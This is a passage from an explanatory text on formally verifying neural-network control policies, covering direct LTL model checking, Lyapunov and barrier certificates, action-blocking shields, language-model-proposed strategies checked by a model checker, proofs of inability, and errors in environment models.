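Fixing the policy also removes the difficulty with hidden facts. A network chooses its actions from what it observes, so its policy is already uniform. The remaining difficulty is size. Positions and speeds vary continuously, so a real system has infinitely many states, and a network's policy can't be written as a short table.

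### Checking the network directly

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) checks networks with memory. In its model, the environment may move to any of several next states at each step. Each agent observes part of the state, and its network uses that observation and its memory to choose an action and update the memory. The system satisfies a property only if the property holds on every path from every permitted starting state.

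Each unit in the networks computes a linear function, and some units then replace negative results with zero. A solver can therefore represent all the states possible after t steps with linear inequalities and yes-or-no variables. In principle, this always gives an answer for a fixed number of steps. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can answer every case for properties with "always" or "eventually", so their tool sometimes returns "unknown".

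The tool first tries a fast method that tracks only the range of each number. In one example, a network receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1. At each step it adds y₁ − y₂ to a total z, which starts at zero and never goes below it. Here y₂ is x₁ + x₂, and y₁ is x₂ − x₁ or zero, whichever is larger. The fast method treats y₁ and y₂ separately. Since y₁ can be as high as 1 and y₂ as low as 0, its upper limit for z rises by 1 at each step. This proves that z is at most 2 after two steps, but not after three. The slower, exact method also uses the fact that y₁ and y₂ depend on the same inputs. It shows that y₁ is never larger than y₂, so z always stays at zero.

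To prove that something always holds, the tool searches for an invariant, a set of states and memories that contains every starting point and the system never leaves. This resembles the controlled invariant sets of control theory, except that the controller's choices are already fixed. To disprove that something eventually happens, the tool searches for a path that returns to an earlier state and memory without reaching the goal, because the system could repeat that loop forever.

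Hosseini and colleagues ran these checks with a limit of 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours:

| Task and property | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|
| a pole on a cart stays near upright forever | two layers of 16 units | proved in 5 to 12 seconds |
| the same | one layer of 16 units | disproved in 2 to 3 seconds |
| the same | one layer of 32 units | two of four checks ran out of time |
| a pendulum sooner or later swings upright | two layers of 10 units | three of four checks ran out of time |
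| a lunar lander's tilt is within a limit after ten steps, in any wind | two layers of 32 units | answered in 7 to 9 minutes |

One layer of 32 units was much harder to check than two layers of 16, so difficulty depends on more than size. For the lander, an earlier exact method took 23 to 37 minutes, and an older one ran out of time from the sixth step onwards. In a test with two or four agents, the time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. The results are big improvements on earlier methods, but the networks are tiny compared with language models, which may have billions of parameters.

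### Certificates

Checking many steps takes a lot of computation because the solver must include a copy of the network for each step. A certificate avoids this by reducing a claim about whole paths to conditions on single steps.

A certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each state. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, use one to prove that a system reaches a goal and avoids unsafe states on the way. For some numbers α, β and ε, with α greater than β and ε greater than zero, V must meet three conditions:

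- In every starting state, V is at most β.
- In every unsafe state, V is at least α.
- From every state outside the goal where V is at most β, the policy's next step lowers V by at least ε.

V must also have a lowest possible value, m. The conditions then suffice for the following reason:

1. The system starts with V at or below β, and V falls at each step until the system reaches the goal.
2. V therefore never gets up to α on the way, so the system never enters an unsafe state.
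3. V can't fall forever. After more than (β − m)/ε steps it would be below m, which is impossible, so the system must reach the goal within (β − m)/ε steps.

For example, suppose the rower starts at the jetty or in the pool, always drifts, and wants to reach the bend without going over the falls. Let V be 2 at the jetty, 1 in the pool, 0 at the bend, and 3 in the rapids and at the falls. All three conditions hold with β = 2, α = 3 and ε = 1, so we know without tracing her path that she reaches the bend within two minutes.

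It doesn't matter where V comes from, as long as someone checks it. Mandal and colleagues therefore use a second neural network as V and train it together with the policy:

1. Train the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning.
2. Adjust the policy and V together until the conditions hold at all the sampled states.
3. Ask a verifier to find any state where a condition fails.
4. If it finds one, add nearby states to the training data and return to step 2. If it proves that there are none, the guarantee is complete.

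They tested this on a simulated spacecraft that must dock with another while staying below a speed limit that drops as it approaches. Ordinary reinforcement learning easily produced policies that docked. But in 4,000 simulated runs for each network design, the share of runs that respected the speed limit ranged from 5% to 100%, and larger networks were not reliably safer. Docking took 50 steps or more on average, too many to check by copying the network.

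Even with certificates, the basic method succeeded in only one of 25 trials of up to 12 hours each, and only for the smallest starting area, a square extending one metre from the target in each direction. Fixing V's values in advance for the goal and the unsafe states extended that distance to three metres. Certificates can also be chained, so that each policy brings the spacecraft into an area where the next policy already has a certificate. Chaining extended the distance to 11 metres, and a chain of five took between 5.7 and 9.1 hours to produce. The policy had two layers of 20 units and the certificate two layers of 30.

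### Certificates when chance plays a part

Mandal and colleagues assume that the policy's action fully determines the next state. *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2022) introduced certificates for systems with random disturbances. The method can check a finished policy, repair one that fails, or train a new one.

*Training with Hard Constraints* (Kong, Escobar and colleagues, 2026) uses a version for systems that change continuously. V must never be negative, must be at most 1 in the starting states and at least β in the unsafe ones, and must fall on average everywhere outside the goal and the unsafe states. The probability that the system reaches the goal without first entering an unsafe state is then at least 1 − 1/β.

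The bound holds because V starts at 1 or less and its average never rises. If the system entered an unsafe state with probability p, those cases alone would make the average at least pβ, so p can't exceed 1/β. With β = 20, the system succeeds at least 95% of the time.

Kong and colleagues also build the proof into the training. They divide the space of states into cells and calculate limits on V and its average rate of change in each cell. They train by reducing a loss, which adds up the worst violations that these limits allow. If the loss reaches zero, the conditions hold at every point of every cell. In the spacecraft experiments, a loss of zero showed only that the conditions held at the sampled states, so a verifier still had to check the rest. In *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026)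 also obtain a proof from a loss of zero, but for the simpler property that a system never reaches an unsafe state.

The number of cells limits this approach. Dividing each quantity into ten parts gives 100,000 cells for five quantities but ten billion for ten. In tests, Kong and colleagues' method worked for systems with up to five quantities. Another version, which uses sampled states instead of cells, handled systems with ten quantities, but it only guarantees with high confidence that V meets the conditions outside a small set of states. If V fails to meet them somewhere in that set, the bound on the probability of success no longer follows.

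### Blocking actions that leave the winning region

Unlike direct checks and certificates, a shield gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on what the network has learned. A shield is software that limits the actions the network can take. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) builds one by computing the winning region for safety. In each state, the shield allows an action only if every state the action may lead to is in that region.

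The rower's winning region for never going over the falls consists of the jetty and the pool. Her shield looks like this:

| Where she is | Row upstream | Drift |
|---|---|---|
| jetty | allowed: she stays at the jetty | allowed: she moves to the pool |
| pool | allowed: she moves to the jetty or stays | blocked: she would move to the bend |

Suppose a network has learned to drift everywhere. Without the shield, she drifts from the jetty over the falls in four minutes. With the shield, she drifts to the pool and then has to row, since that is the only action the shield allows there. She can never get to the bend, because no allowed action leads there. This argument doesn't depend on the network, so it holds for every network, including one that is still learning by trial and error.

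The shield has to act early. If it blocked only the actions that lead straight to the falls, it would let her drift from the pool to the bend and into the rapids, where a headwind could take her over the falls even if she rowed. But it shouldn't block more than necessary. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) proves that a shield based on the most permissive winning policy blocks an action only if that action leads out of the winning region.

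The model must also get the order of moves right. *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021) defines the game so that the player who has to stay safe sees the opponent's action before choosing its own. A tank controller that can only open or shut a valve can keep the level normal if it moves second, because it can match the valve to the pump. A shield computed this way would be useless for a controller that has to set the valve first.

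If no action is completely safe, a shield can allow a small risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in a grid world with lava and a slippery floor, where the shield blocks any action whose risk exceeds 1% or, in a stricter version, 0.1%. The paper's tool calculates this risk for each action separately, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that repeatedly takes allowed risks can therefore exceed the limit overall. If it takes an independent 1% risk 100 times, its chance of ending up in the lava is about 63%.

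This kind of shield can't guarantee progress. The shielded rower might stay at the jetty forever, so guaranteeing that she reaches the bend would require a different proof.

### Strategies proposed by a language model

A certificate can come from an unreliable source because a reliable check follows. Aruta and colleagues apply the same idea to natural strategies, the short lists of rules described earlier. The language model Qwen3-32B takes a description of a game, a coalition, a goal and a limit on complexity, and proposes a strategy. A model checker, a program that tests the strategy against every possible reply, then accepts or rejects it. If the checker rejects the strategy but some winning strategy may still exist, the language model receives an explanation and tries again.

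Suppose the rower has to leave the jetty whenever she is there and never go over the falls. If the language model proposes "always drift", the checker rejects it because the path through the pool, the bend and the rapids leads to the falls. If it proposes "always row", the checker rejects that too, because she never leaves the jetty. Wrong proposals waste time, but provided the checker works correctly, no number of them can lead to a false guarantee, because the system accepts only what the checker has proved.

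The two failures also don't show that the task is impossible. The strategy "drift at the jetty, otherwise row" achieves it, but the language model hadn't proposed it. Even a thousand failed proposals would leave most possible strategies untested.

Aruta and colleagues use an ordinary ATL check to prove that no short policy achieves the goal. The check covers every policy, however complicated, so if it shows that none works, no short one does either. If it shows that some policy works, there may or may not be a short one, since every winning policy may be too complicated.

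They tested the system on part of a new dataset of 4,211 games, each with a goal. Experts wrote the first games by hand, on topics such as robotics, traffic and access control, and included some goals that the coalition could not achieve. The researchers then produced variants by renaming parts, changing the limits on complexity and altering the moves. They kept all variants of a game in the same part of the dataset, so that the system could not do well just because a renamed copy of a test game had been used during development.

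The system gave the right result in 92% of 1,411 games. This figure includes games where it correctly proposed nothing, so it is not the share of solvable games that it solved. The checker rejected the language model's final proposal in 41 games. In another 72, the language model proposed nothing usable although the ATL check had found that a winning policy existed. Some of these 72 may not be mistakes, because every winning policy may have exceeded the complexity limit. The 1,411 games exclude 51 others in which the language model's answer was cut off or unreadable. Counting those as failures lowers the figure to about 89%.

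### Proving that a system is unable to do something

Verifying a policy shows what that policy does. It doesn't show what the system is unable to do, because another policy might do it. A claim of inability has to cover every policy that the action set allows. Three claims about harm that sound alike therefore need different proofs:

| Claim | Policies covered | What has to be true of the environment |
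|---|---|---|
| the network in use avoids harm | one | none of its behaviours leads to harm |
| the system is unable to ensure harm | all | for each policy, at least one behaviour avoids harm |
| the system cannot cause harm | all | none of its behaviours leads to harm, whatever the policy |

Retraining the network replaces the policy in use. A proof that the old network avoids harm doesn't apply to the new one, so someone has to repeat the check. Proofs of the other two claims still hold because they already covered the new policy. They cover all four sets of policies distinguished for trained systems, including every policy that fine-tuning or a clever prompt could bring out.

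For example, training left the tank controller always choosing "open", so it doesn't guarantee a normal level. It is still able to guarantee one, because retraining could give it the policy "always half". If its valve has jammed open, it is unable to guarantee a normal level, however it is trained.

A shield can establish the strongest of the three claims. Every policy that uses only the actions the shield allows keeps the rower above the falls in any wind, so the shielded system cannot take her over the falls. The proof remains valid after retraining as long as the shield stays in place. But if the agent can switch the shield off, the model has to include that action.

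Computing a winning region covers every policy at once, so a proof doesn't have to examine them one at a time. For example, the rapids lie outside the rower's winning region, so no policy can guarantee her safety from there.

Partial information seems to make this much harder, because whether a team with memory can ensure an outcome is undecidable in general. But one can often prove that a team can't ensure an outcome by assuming it has more information than it does. Better observation never reduces what agents can ensure, so if a team that sees everything can't ensure the outcome, a team that sees less can't either. If the better-informed team can ensure it, the result is inconclusive. The ATL check for natural strategies also rules out a small set of policies by ruling out a larger one that contains it.

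### When the model is wrong

All these proofs are about a model of the environment, so they apply to the real system only as far as the model is correct. Suppose that after heavy rain, a headwind can push the rower from the pool to the bend even while she rows. The shield still allows her to row in the pool, because its model doesn't include this possibility. She may then go over the falls even though the proof contains no mistake.

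*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* makes this condition explicit. The agent wins the game if the environment does something that the model rules out, because the agent only has to be safe in environments that match the model. An operator who watches for such events can learn that the model is wrong and that the guarantee no longer applies.

A model that leaves out something the environment can do may produce a false guarantee, as with the heavy rain. A false proof of inability may result if the model leaves out something the agent can do, for instance if nobody knew that the tank controller could also switch the pump, or if it includes something the environment can't really do. In the river model, the rower can't ensure that she gets from the pool back to the jetty, but only because the model allows the headwind to last forever. An engineer who adds imaginary dangers as a precaution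 therefore makes guarantees more trustworthy but proofs of inability less trustworthy.

The proofs for trained networks also contain approximations. Hosseini and colleagues replace the curved functions in their environments with straight pieces. Mandal and colleagues use a linear approximation of orbital motion and check the spacecraft only at regular intervals.

A stricter certificate condition can allow for such errors. If the model's prediction of V after the next step may be off by as much as 0.1, the policy has to lower V by at least ε + 0.1 in the model to ensure that V falls by at least ε in reality. *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and Yang, 2026) also uses a condition that allows for modelling error, for groups of robots and lines of vehicles. The limit on the error has to come from measurements of the real system, so the proof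 is only as reliable as those measurements.
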